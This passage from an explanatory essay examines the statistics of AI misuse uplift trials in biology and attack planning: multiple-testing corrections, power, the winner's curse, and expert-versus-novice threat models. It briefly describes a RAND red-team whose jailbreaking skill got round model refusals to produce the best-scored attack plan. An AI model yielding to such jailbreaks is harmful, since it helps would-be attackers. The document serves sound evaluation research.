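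Whether researchers should correct for multiple tests depends on what they would count as a positive result. If they would conclude that AI helps from a significant difference on any one test, they need a correction, because each test is another chance to be wrong. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that a model gives material uplift if *any* of their measures passes, so without a correction, adding measures would have made a false alarm more likely. A correction does not make a positive finding impossible, since they still found material uplift for radiological plans, though in none of the other three fields.

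If researchers instead choose one outcome in advance and base their conclusion on it alone, they don't need to correct for multiple tests. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, which advises clinical researchers, recommends exactly one primary outcome, stated in the protocol. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also allows a combined score if researchers fix and justify its weights beforehand.

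OpenAI did not present any of its five measures as primary. Marcus reasonably argues that accuracy was the natural choice, since OpenAI listed it first and used it in its headline finding. Averaging over the five tasks is natural too. But he made this argument after seeing the results, and someone else could defensibly have picked completeness, or combined it with accuracy, and then looked at experts, students or everyone.

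Choosing a test after seeing the data raises the error rate even if a person runs only one test, because the data have influenced the choice. With five measures and two groups of participants, there are ten totals to choose from. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the chance of at least one false positive in ten comparisons as 40%, so someone who always picked the most striking total would report an effect that often when there was none. That figure assumes the tests are independent, but people who write accurate answers probably write complete ones too, so the real rate would be lower, though still above 5%.

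The total accuracy result is therefore suggestive evidence that GPT-4 helped. It is stronger evidence than OpenAI's "not significant" implies, but weaker than if OpenAI had named the outcome in advance. How much weaker depends on the p-value, which the footnote omits. A p-value of 0.04 would not remain significant after correcting for testing experts and students separately, but one of 0.002 would remain significant after correcting for all ten totals.

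A company testing its own product may prefer not to find an effect, whereas the usual worry about multiple testing assumes that researchers want to find one. Splitting one question into 50 tests and then correcting for all of them makes a null result more likely, and Marcus thinks OpenAI did this inadvertently. Naming a single outcome before the trial prevents researchers from searching many outcomes for an effect or using extra tests to hide one.

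Statisticians have not agreed on a general rule for when to correct for multiple tests. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* cites some who would correct in exploratory work but not when the hypothesis is specific and missing an effect is dangerous, as with an airport metal detector. It cites others who recommend correcting only for specific hypotheses, because exploratory work often has no clear set of tests to correct for.

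One less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own limit. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers then find the largest p-value that meets its limit, and count it and all the smaller ones as significant. If the five p-values equalled those limits, all five would pass, but only the first would pass Bonferroni. The procedure suits a study like OpenAI's, in which several related measures may each show a modest gain.

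Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) largely side with Marcus in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They warn that strict corrections can hide real risks in misuse trials, where missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm, and ask researchers to report p-values both with and without correction. If OpenAI had reported both, readers could have judged how much the correction mattered.

### What 25 people per arm leave open

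Marcus's second objection, which does not depend on the correction, is that with 25 people per arm, OpenAI had certainly not shown that GPT-4 makes no important difference. He thinks a larger sample would probably have produced a significant result. Walsh also notes that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, it can be used to estimate the uncertainty in that result. To be significant in a one-sided test with 25 people per arm, a gain has to be at least 1.68 times its standard error, so the standard error would have been at most 0.52 points. At its widest, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points, so the experts' true gain could have been zero or twice the observed one. OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous, so it could not have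 called even a precise estimate safe.

Marcus is right on this point, but "doubt" about significance in a larger trial is only a guess. If the true effect is zero, more participants would shrink the observed gap towards zero as well as narrow the interval. Walsh's wording is more careful because it covers only the case where the differences stay the same.

Marcus also compared the result to coin flips. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the threshold of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coins all come up heads only 1 time in 32, so he called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

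But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the random assignment happened to put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task, so the five comparisons are not independent. If GPT-4 has no effect and average scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the GPT-4 arm leads on all five tasks is 1 in 32 when a person's scores on different tasks are uncorrelated. The chance rises to 1 in 6 if the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5, and to 1 in 2 if it is perfect.

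The same problem affects a remark that Marcus quotes from an academic friend, who expected a combined analysis to be overwhelmingly significant because 9 of the 10 comparisons favoured GPT-4. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of nine or more favouring it would be about 1%. But the comparisons came from two groups of people who each did five tasks, and with a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the chance is about 8%.

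The t-test on total accuracy avoids this mistake because it uses one number per person, so each arm counts as 25 observations, not 125. It is Marcus's best argument, and the coin flips don't strengthen it.

### Why a significant result would not settle it either

Even if OpenAI had reported the gain in total accuracy as significant, the estimate of 0.88 points could have been far too high. With 25 people per arm, a gap is significant in a one-sided test only if it exceeds about 0.47 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, every trial with a significant improvement will therefore overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.3, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A stricter threshold makes the overstatement worse. At a significance level of 0.001, the gap has to exceed 0.87 standard deviations, more than four times the true effect.

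*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. This is one reason to repeat a surprising finding before relying on its size.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of its Claude 4 models had only 8 to 10 people per condition, so only a large observed effect could be statistically significant. In a table of past trials, Vaccaro and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI, which was significant. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not. These results don't show that Opus gave uplift and Sonnet gave none, because the trial was too small to distinguish even a 70% improvement from chance. The equivalent ratio for OpenAI's study was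 1.15.

Marcus does not apply this caution evenly. He argues that 25 people per arm are too few to support reassurance, but he treats the fourfold difference on the formulation task as eye-opening, even though it rests on five people in total. If one more expert without GPT-4 and one fewer with it had reached the threshold, the ratio would have been 1.5. His proposal for a new study is better than his reading of the data. He suggests repeating the trial with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, without a Bonferroni correction.

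Even a very small trial can detect a very large effect, as the Opus result suggests, so "too small to show anything" is also an exaggeration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, accepts that small studies can be valuable if evaluators do not overstate their findings.

### Ten people and no significance test

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory drew a more radical conclusion from its own small trial. Its paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argues that researchers should largely stop looking for statistical significance in uplift trials and instead study how AI helps or hinders people.

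The pilot had ten novices, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with only the internet. They tried over three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try a second time. A final chemical test checked whether the protein was present.

| Measure of success | AI arm | Internet arm | One-sided p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all steps on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 |
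| Completed all steps within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Chemical test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 |

AI looks very helpful in the first row, which gives a risk ratio of 3, and only slightly helpful in the second. The difference comes from a handful of second attempts, which were not independent work because experts gave stuck participants brief guidance. The team says the results are consistent with uplift but that the pilot lacked the power to establish it.

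Once three of the five people without AI had succeeded within two attempts, no result in the AI arm could have been significant, because even five successes out of five would have given a p-value of 0.22. The task was too easy to reveal a difference between the arms. The team recommends choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, or making an ordinary task harder by limiting the time or supplying mislabelled samples.

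The team does not think a formal significance test makes sense, because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is so hard to measure. It also argues that regulators and designers do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer, and would learn more from watching how people use the model and recording in detail the mistakes they make at each step. The team recommends dividing the work into separate segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next.

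Its best example came from preparing the pilot. Volunteers first used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. An average score would not have revealed either problem. The team suggests that the first problem also points to a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

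Rodriguez and colleagues later found from transcripts and notebooks that many novices had used the wrong pieces of DNA, which supports this approach. But to show that AI causes a particular mistake, researchers have to show that people without AI make it less often, and with five people per arm that comparison is as imprecise as the comparison of success rates. The claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is also doubtful. Gupta and colleagues set pass-or-fail criteria to get one, and Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse before releasing its model more widely.

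The Los Alamos team still favors larger studies, all else being equal, because they capture more of the ways people use AI. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failed attempt, the AI arm should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even that may be too few. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a 95% chance would require about 300 people.

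## The case that the average is the wrong thing to measure

Some critics argue that trials of AI misuse measure the wrong quantity, and that enrolling thousands of participants would only measure it more precisely. A trial measures how a model changes the results of a typical volunteer, but a catastrophe needs only one person or team that is both able and willing to cause it. A model could do nothing for typical volunteers and still give one capable team what it lacked.

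### RAND's fifteen teams

An early example is the red-team study RAND published in January 2024, in which people played the attackers. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 main teams of three, ideally a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios, as a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Each member could work up to 80 hours.

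Four judges with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalises uneven scores. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 would have a viability of 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 would have a viability of 3.

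| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most difficult biologically) | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 (easiest biologically) | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with.

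With so few teams, a single one can change the average a lot. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and RAND suspects that it underperformed. Leaving out that scenario widens AI's disadvantage from 0.22 to 0.57 points. The AI teams' scores also varied more than the others, and AI teams got both the best and the worst of the 12 scores. AI may have helped some teams and hindered others, but because two thirds of the teams had AI, they would get both the best and the worst score by chance 42% of the time.

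RAND also gave AI to three more teams, all in scenario 3. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking, or getting round a model's refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this team after seeing the others struggle to get useful answers. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The main AI teams in the same scenario averaged 2.81, and the internet-only team scored 3.57.

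Three teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, LLM B, and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. An average difference of 0.22 points is tiny compared with that spread. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up appeared to matter more than whether it had AI.

RAND's evidence suggests that the 5.24 does not measure what skilled users can get out of a model. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, the researchers attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. The team also did not rely on the model for its central tactics.

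The score is also not quite comparable with the others. Only four judges assessed the plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off would leave 4.74, still the best in scenario 3 but below the 5.11 in scenario 2. No similar team worked without AI, so nobody knows what these people would have scored with the internet alone. The result shows that people without formal expertise can outscore better-qualified teams, which is a reason not to rely on averages, but we can learn very little about AI from one team.

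The study also tested only models with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more forthcoming, but its answers came in small pieces and needed checking. The scenario 1 team liked LLM B and felt they were getting the information they needed, but they had the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

In a more recent RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This conclusion is much more worrying than the earlier result for an average team, but it does not contradict that result, because it concerns newer models and what a motivated user could achieve.

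### One success is enough

In his critique of OpenAI's GPT-4 study, Marcus argues that if a model helps even one malicious expert create a deadly pathogen, it matters little that most users gain nothing. He compares this to viruses. Nearly all of them are far less harmful than the one that caused Covid-19, but that didn't make the pandemic any less harmful. He also points out that OpenAI's participants worked alone for a limited time, whereas a real group could share the work, keep going for much longer and learn from its failures.

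Marcus is right that the harm from one success could outweigh everything else, but the average can still be the right thing to measure. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and AI raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The average effect is only 0.1 percentage points, but the expected number of successful attacks doubles from one to two. If a trial recorded real success among people who resembled real attackers, its average effect would be what a government needed to know. But the trial would need about 18,500 people per arm to detect an effect this small with 80% power.

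An average of scores is misleading because it treats gains of the same size as equal. On RAND's scale, a gain from 2 to 4 counts as much as a gain from 6 to 8, but only the second turns a flawed plan into a satisfactory one. The average is also misleading when volunteers differ from attackers in ways that affect how much AI helps them. Increasing the sample size does not fix either problem.

Counting the teams that reach a dangerous score would be closer to what Marcus cares about, but RAND's study is too small for that as well. Eleven teams had AI, and none reached a score of 7. Even if 24% of such teams could reach it, there would be a 5% chance that none in a sample of eleven would.

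Marcus's argument also doesn't show that a model makes an attack more likely, because one successful attack would do terrible harm with or without AI. Taken alone, the argument would count equally against search engines and scientific journals, and the journals seem to have helped RAND's best team more than the model did.

Persistence is a more concrete reason to look past the typical participant. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long would-be attackers would keep trying. Of those willing to put in one month, Righetti estimates that about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of building a known virus such as influenza after three months of work in a proper laboratory, and a 7% chance after twelve. Combining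 these estimates, Righetti finds that 63% of the expected successes come from the few who persist for at least a year.

An eight-week trial is too short to identify any of those people. These are guesses about behaviour that nobody has measured, but if they are roughly right, the average participant is a poor guide to the person who eventually succeeds. Trials could still be useful, because if most would-be attackers give up early, a model would have to help people in their first three to six months to greatly increase the total number of successes. A trial of a few months could observe at least part of that period.

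### Why experts might gain first

Another objection, raised in 2026, was that the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues had tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time novices with AI can complete difficult laboratory work, people with partial training may have been using the same models for years to get past particular obstacles. On this view, a novice trial would reveal the risk too late, and a company that waited for novices to succeed could keep releasing more capable models in the meantime.

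Those who make this argument add that past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 US anthrax mailings, was an anthrax researcher.

Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, by the estimate Righetti cites, yet failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin. Its failures, despite trained members and a large budget, suggest that biology is hard for experts too. But Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of its botulinum toxin attack to a poor understanding of the bacterium. A knowledgeable assistant might fill that kind of gap, and a trial with beginners would not reveal it. Two cases are also too few to establish who is likely to attack next, especially since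 the public rarely hears of plots that ended early.

There is little evidence so far on whether experts gain first. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy rose by more than the students' did, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts may also have less to gain, because some of them can already do the work. They are also harder to study than novices. One postdoctoral researcher may have three years of experience with cell culture and another none, and such differences can obscure the effect of AI. Supporters of expert trials therefore favour crossover designs.

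### Counting the novices

The main reply to the expert argument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the opportunity. There would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only an expected 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology PhDs, or roughly an 18% chance of at least one. Novices would then be the larger source of risk unless each expert was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

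This estimate depends on treating intent as equally common in both groups and leaving out the chance of success. The 300 million also includes children and people with no money for equipment.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* gives a similar argument without the arithmetic. It holds that bioterrorism is rare mostly because it is technically difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. This record can't confirm the argument, because biological attacks would be rare whether many people wanted to carry one out but couldn't, or hardly anyone wanted to.

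Righetti makes the estimate properly, though many of his inputs are guesses. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic with a known virus, so it excludes organisations like Aum Shinrikyo. He divides the world's potential attackers by education and counts only those who could afford the equipment. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his central estimates. The AI scenario assumes that an AI model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to build an influenza virus in a laboratory and also helps people produce satisfactory attack plans.

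| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Of those, could also overcome obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of the risk without such a model | 74% | 19% | 6% |
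| Share of the risk in the AI scenario | 21% | 60% | 18% |

On these figures, experts account for most of the current risk even though graduates and others outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. The AI scenario raises the number of people able to carry out such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, with nearly all of the increase outside the expert group, and raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The expert argument therefore fits the present better, while the argument from numbers describes what a much more helpful model could change. A government would need to test both groups to learn about both.

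The shift towards novices follows partly from the scenario's assumptions. Righetti assumes that the model multiplies graduates' success in the laboratory by 11 but only doubles experts', and that more non-experts would try once they knew AI could help. A model that helped experts just as much would not cause this shift.

Even the ranking of current risk depends on intent. Righetti assumes that experts are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. If intent were equally common in all three groups, as in the simple estimate, the experts' share of the current risk would fall from 74% to 16%. Yet the evidence on intent is among the weakest for any input, and Righetti's ranges for it span a factor of 100. Uplift trials can't measure intent, however many people take part, but he thinks government agencies may hold private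 data that would narrow the ranges.

### How many steps, and which is hardest

A more general version of the same debate predates chatbots. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the small number who are well resourced. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps from intent to a biological event, in which an actor has to complete every step.

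Under the model's assumptions, power (meaning resources and ability) follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors, then climbing steeply and levelling off near certainty. The steps are independent, so an actor's chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances for each step.

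An invented example shows why the number of steps matters so much. Say that a weak actor has a 10% chance at each step and a strong one has 90%, and that there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one. If everyone tries, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by 10,000 weak actors | Successes by one strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
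| 3 | 10 | 0.73 |

With five steps, the perpetrator is more likely to be the single strong actor than one of the weak actors. With four steps, it is more likely to be one of the weak actors, and with three, far more likely. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern in the full model. If an event occurred, the expected perpetrator would be highly powered, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

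An AI model that made one step trivial would effectively shorten the chain, which could change who poses the greatest danger even if the average trial volunteer still failed at the remaining steps. But the steps are not independent, because the same people tend to do well at all of them. Multiplying the average chances of success at each step therefore underestimates the weak group's chance of completing them all.

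Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, builds on this to reject the fear of novices almost entirely. He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors pose most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of their main result. He argues that for a new agent to cause a global catastrophe, its makers would have to know how it spreads in the real world, which they cannot calculate from its design. Finding out would be slow, expensive and at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks better AI would not make it easier, because it depends on data from the outside world. In his view, only a deliberate, well-funded programme could manage it, and governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting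 what large numbers of people can access.

If Montague is right, helping novices with laboratory work does little to increase the risk of the worst outcomes. But he does not measure the difficulty he describes, and his argument applies to new agents. He accepts that smallpox is an exception, but expects that governments could contain it because they know the disease so well. Righetti models known viruses and counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimates that a released virus would have about a 20% chance of causing one, based largely on private conversations with experts.

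The disagreement affects how much any laboratory trial can reveal. The trial by Hong and colleagues covered only the laboratory work. If the hardest step for an attacker comes before or after that work, a larger version of the trial would estimate AI's effect on one of the easier steps.

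## How large an effect the trials could have detected

Even a trial that covers the right step will probably miss a real effect there if it has too few participants. The table gives the minimum detectable effect on scored work for arms of the sizes used in real trials, assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if the true effect of AI is 0.3 SD, which would lift an average person above about 62% of the people without AI.

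| People per arm | A trial with groups of about this size | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 1.57 SD | 12% |
| 10 | Anthropic's 2025 trial | 1.11 SD | 16% |
| 25 | OpenAI, for experts or students | 0.70 SD | 28% |
| 50 | Gupta and colleagues, in each field | 0.50 SD | 44% |
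| 75 | Hong and colleagues | 0.41 SD | 58% |

The trials in the first and last rows mostly recorded passes and failures, so those rows show what arms of that size could detect if researchers scored the work instead. The first row also understates the minimum detectable effect, because researchers have to estimate the SD from the same ten people. Allowing for that raises it to about 1.7 SD, which means AI would have to lift the average person above about 96% of those without it.

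### What scored trials could see

RAND's trial of attack planning compared four internet-only teams with eight teams that had AI. Judging by the spread of the published scores, AI would have had to raise the average score by about 1.2 points on the nine-point scale, from 3.5 to 4.7, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A half-point gain would usually not have been statistically significant.

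Gupta and colleagues had more power than their group sizes suggest. To measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch, they compared the 35 to 49 people in each field who started with the model with all 85 to 92 who started without it. This was about as precise as a comparison with 50 to 63 people in each arm, and it could detect an effect of 0.44 to 0.50 SD without a correction for multiple tests. The radiological comparison was the least precise of the four, with only 35 people starting with the model, but it was the only one in which the team found material uplift.

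Their requirement of a gain of at least 10% of the scale's range also limits power in a way that adding participants cannot fix. If the true gain is exactly 10%, the observed gain will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. The model must also meet the threshold when people use it to revise an existing plan, so a model with a true gain of exactly 10% in both comparisons would pass on a given measure no more than half the time, although it has several measures on which it could pass.

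Correcting for 50 tests raises the minimum detectable effect at 25 people per arm to 1.11 SD. If AI added 0.70 SD, the correction would reduce the chance of detecting that effect on a given test from 80% to 27%, and getting back to 80% would take 63 people per arm. For a true effect of 0.3 SD, the chance would fall from 28% to 2%.

With the usual target of 80% power, a trial has a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger the worse mistake in misuse trials, so they recommend at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. By that standard, a trial with 25 people per arm can detect only effects of 0.93 SD or larger. Detecting 0.3 SD would take about 240 people per arm, compared with about 140 for 80% power. None of the trials in the table comes close to either number.

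### When almost nobody succeeds

A pass-or-fail trial with a fairly large number of participants can still lose most of its power if few of them succeed. When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes, and the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms.

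For an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate, the standard error can be at most 0.28, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by 2.49. As a rule of thumb, that takes nearly 60 successes, about 19 without AI and 39 with it, whether the trial has 200 participants or 20,000. Hong and colleagues recorded nine successes, far fewer than this requires.

They had expected about 45, from planned success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The 18.8% came from pilot simulations in which people without AI succeeded at cell culture 53% of the time, at molecular cloning 58.5% and at virus production 42%, with some overlap between those who succeeded at cell culture and at virus production. In the trial, 55% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, close to the simulated rate, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Outside forecasters also overestimated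 the success rates. If their median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it had been correct, the trial would have had about 76% power instead of the planned 90%.

The planned rates correspond to an odds ratio of 2.9. After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated their power using the 6.6% success rate observed without AI. At that rate, the trial had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. If AI doubled the odds of success, nine or ten of the 77 people in the AI arm would be expected to finish, compared with the five of 76 who finished in the internet arm. A difference of four or five people can easily arise by chance.

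Even those figures are probably too high. They are close to what the z-test in the original plan would give, but the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts. With five successes in the internet arm, the result would have been significant under Fisher's test only if at least 13 people in the AI arm had succeeded. The exact power of that test is about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3.

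The next table shows how many people are needed to detect the same doubling of the odds at different base rates, using a one-sided z-test with 80% power.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate if AI doubles the odds | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | about 110 |
| 18.8% (planned by Hong and colleagues) | 32% | about 140 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12% | about 320 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,900 |

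At the observed base rate, the trial would have needed about four times as many people as it had, and about 350 per arm with Fisher's test. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilots to estimate the base rate better, or giving participants more time so that more of them finish.

A trial can still detect an effect when nobody succeeds without AI, because any success in the AI arm then counts as evidence. The Los Alamos team recommended tasks that almost nobody can do without AI for this reason, but its own pilot was far too small to benefit. If none of five people succeeds without AI, at least four of the five with AI have to succeed for a significant result. For an 80% chance of that, AI would have to raise the success rate from zero to 83%. With ten people per arm, a rise to about 50% would be enough.

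Scored tasks have the same problem if most people score zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial with ten people per arm, in which eight people in the higher-scoring arm and nine in the other scored zero. The arms averaged 6.6 and 0.4, a ratio of more than 16, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the higher arm's total. Without that person, the ratio would be just under 3. The arm with the top scorer would have averaged at least four times as much as the other however the participants were assigned, so a large ratio was nearly certain even if the model made no difference. Comparing only how many people scored above zero gives two out of ten against one out of ten, with a one-sided p-value of 0.5.

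The minimum detectable effects in the first table do not apply to such data. Their calculation relies on scores being spread fairly evenly around an average, but here one person's score determines both the average and the spread.

### Power calculated after the result

When a trial finds nothing significant, researchers often calculate its power afterward. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended this practice, and argued that it is fundamentally flawed.

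They first criticize "observed power", which is the power the trial would have if the true effect were exactly the effect it observed. Observed power adds no new information because it is just the p-value in another form. In a one-sided z-test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.08 gives 41%. Every non-significant result in such a test therefore has an observed power below 50%, so nobody can use a low figure to excuse a particular null result.

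Observed power can also lead people to the opposite of the correct conclusion. Suppose two trials both find no significant effect, but the first has the smaller p-value and so the higher observed power. Someone who reasons that a powerful trial would have found a real effect will take the first trial as better evidence that AI has no effect, even though its data are stronger evidence of one.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. The observed power for the main outcome is therefore about 2%, which is lower than the 5% chance of a significant result if the model had no effect. Observed power can't be used to judge how large an effect the trial could have detected.

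Hong and colleagues' power estimates of 36% and 73% do not have this defect. The team chose the odds ratios of 2 and 3 itself and took only the base rate from the data, so anyone who knew the base rate could have done the same calculation before the trial began. The main weakness is the imprecise base rate, which comes from only five successes out of 76. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, and over that range the power to detect a doubling of the odds runs from about 20% to 50%.

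Hoenig and Heisey's second objection does apply to some uses of these figures. The trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and found no significant effect, but this does not by itself show that an odds ratio of 3 is unlikely. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of about 1 just misses significance in a two-sided test. The test had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, but 4 lies inside the 95% confidence interval, so the result does not rule it out.

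They recommend looking at the interval instead, because it uses the result itself, not just the fact that it was non-significant. At the observed base rate, an odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.65, just above the interval's upper end of 2.62 for the core tasks. A doubling of the odds corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.88, well inside the interval. The data therefore count against a tripling of the odds but are compatible with a doubling.

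Low power and a wide interval both result from having so few successes, so critics who have already pointed out that the interval includes a doubling add nothing by saying that the trial had only 36% power to detect one. Power is most useful before a trial, when there is no interval yet.

### Why significant results from small trials are too large

Small trials also mislead when they find a statistically significant effect, because their significant estimates tend to be too large (the winner's curse). *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures this with an exaggeration ratio. To calculate it, researchers assume a true effect, imagine repeating the trial many times, and divide the average absolute value of the significant estimates by the true effect.

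Suppose AI truly adds 0.3 SD and a trial has 25 people per arm. A one-sided test gives a significant result in 28% of such trials, and the significant estimates average 0.64 SD, which is 2.1 times the true effect. With a two-sided test, this exaggeration ratio is 2.4.

The ratio falls sharply as the trial gets larger. For the same true effect and a one-sided test, it is 4.5 with five people per arm, 3.2 with ten, 1.6 with 50 and 1.4 with 75. At 25 people per arm, correcting for 50 tests raises the ratio from 2.1 to 3.3.

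With 80% power in a two-sided test, significant results overstate the true effect by only 12% on average. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that below 10% a significant result may well have the wrong sign. In one of their examples, a study reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Opinion polls suggested that any true difference was at most 2 points. If it was 2 points, a significant result from a study of that precision would overstate it almost tenfold on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

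Getting the sign of the effect wrong is a smaller worry for most misuse trials. With 25 people per arm and a true benefit of 0.3 SD, fewer than 1% of the significant results from a two-sided test would wrongly show that AI made people perform worse. With a true benefit of 0.1 SD, 16% would.

The method has critics. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman now describes these calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them both before and after a study. The ratio depends on the true effect, which is what the trial was meant to find out, so nobody can correct a published estimate by dividing it by 2.1. But even without knowing the exact effect, the calculation shows what happens when people pay attention only to significant results.

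The exaggeration comes from this selection. If researchers publish every trial, the estimates will be right on average. A preregistered trial that would have been published whatever it found therefore deserves more trust than one that people cite because its result was striking. A single small trial can still be far off in either direction, and its interval will show this.

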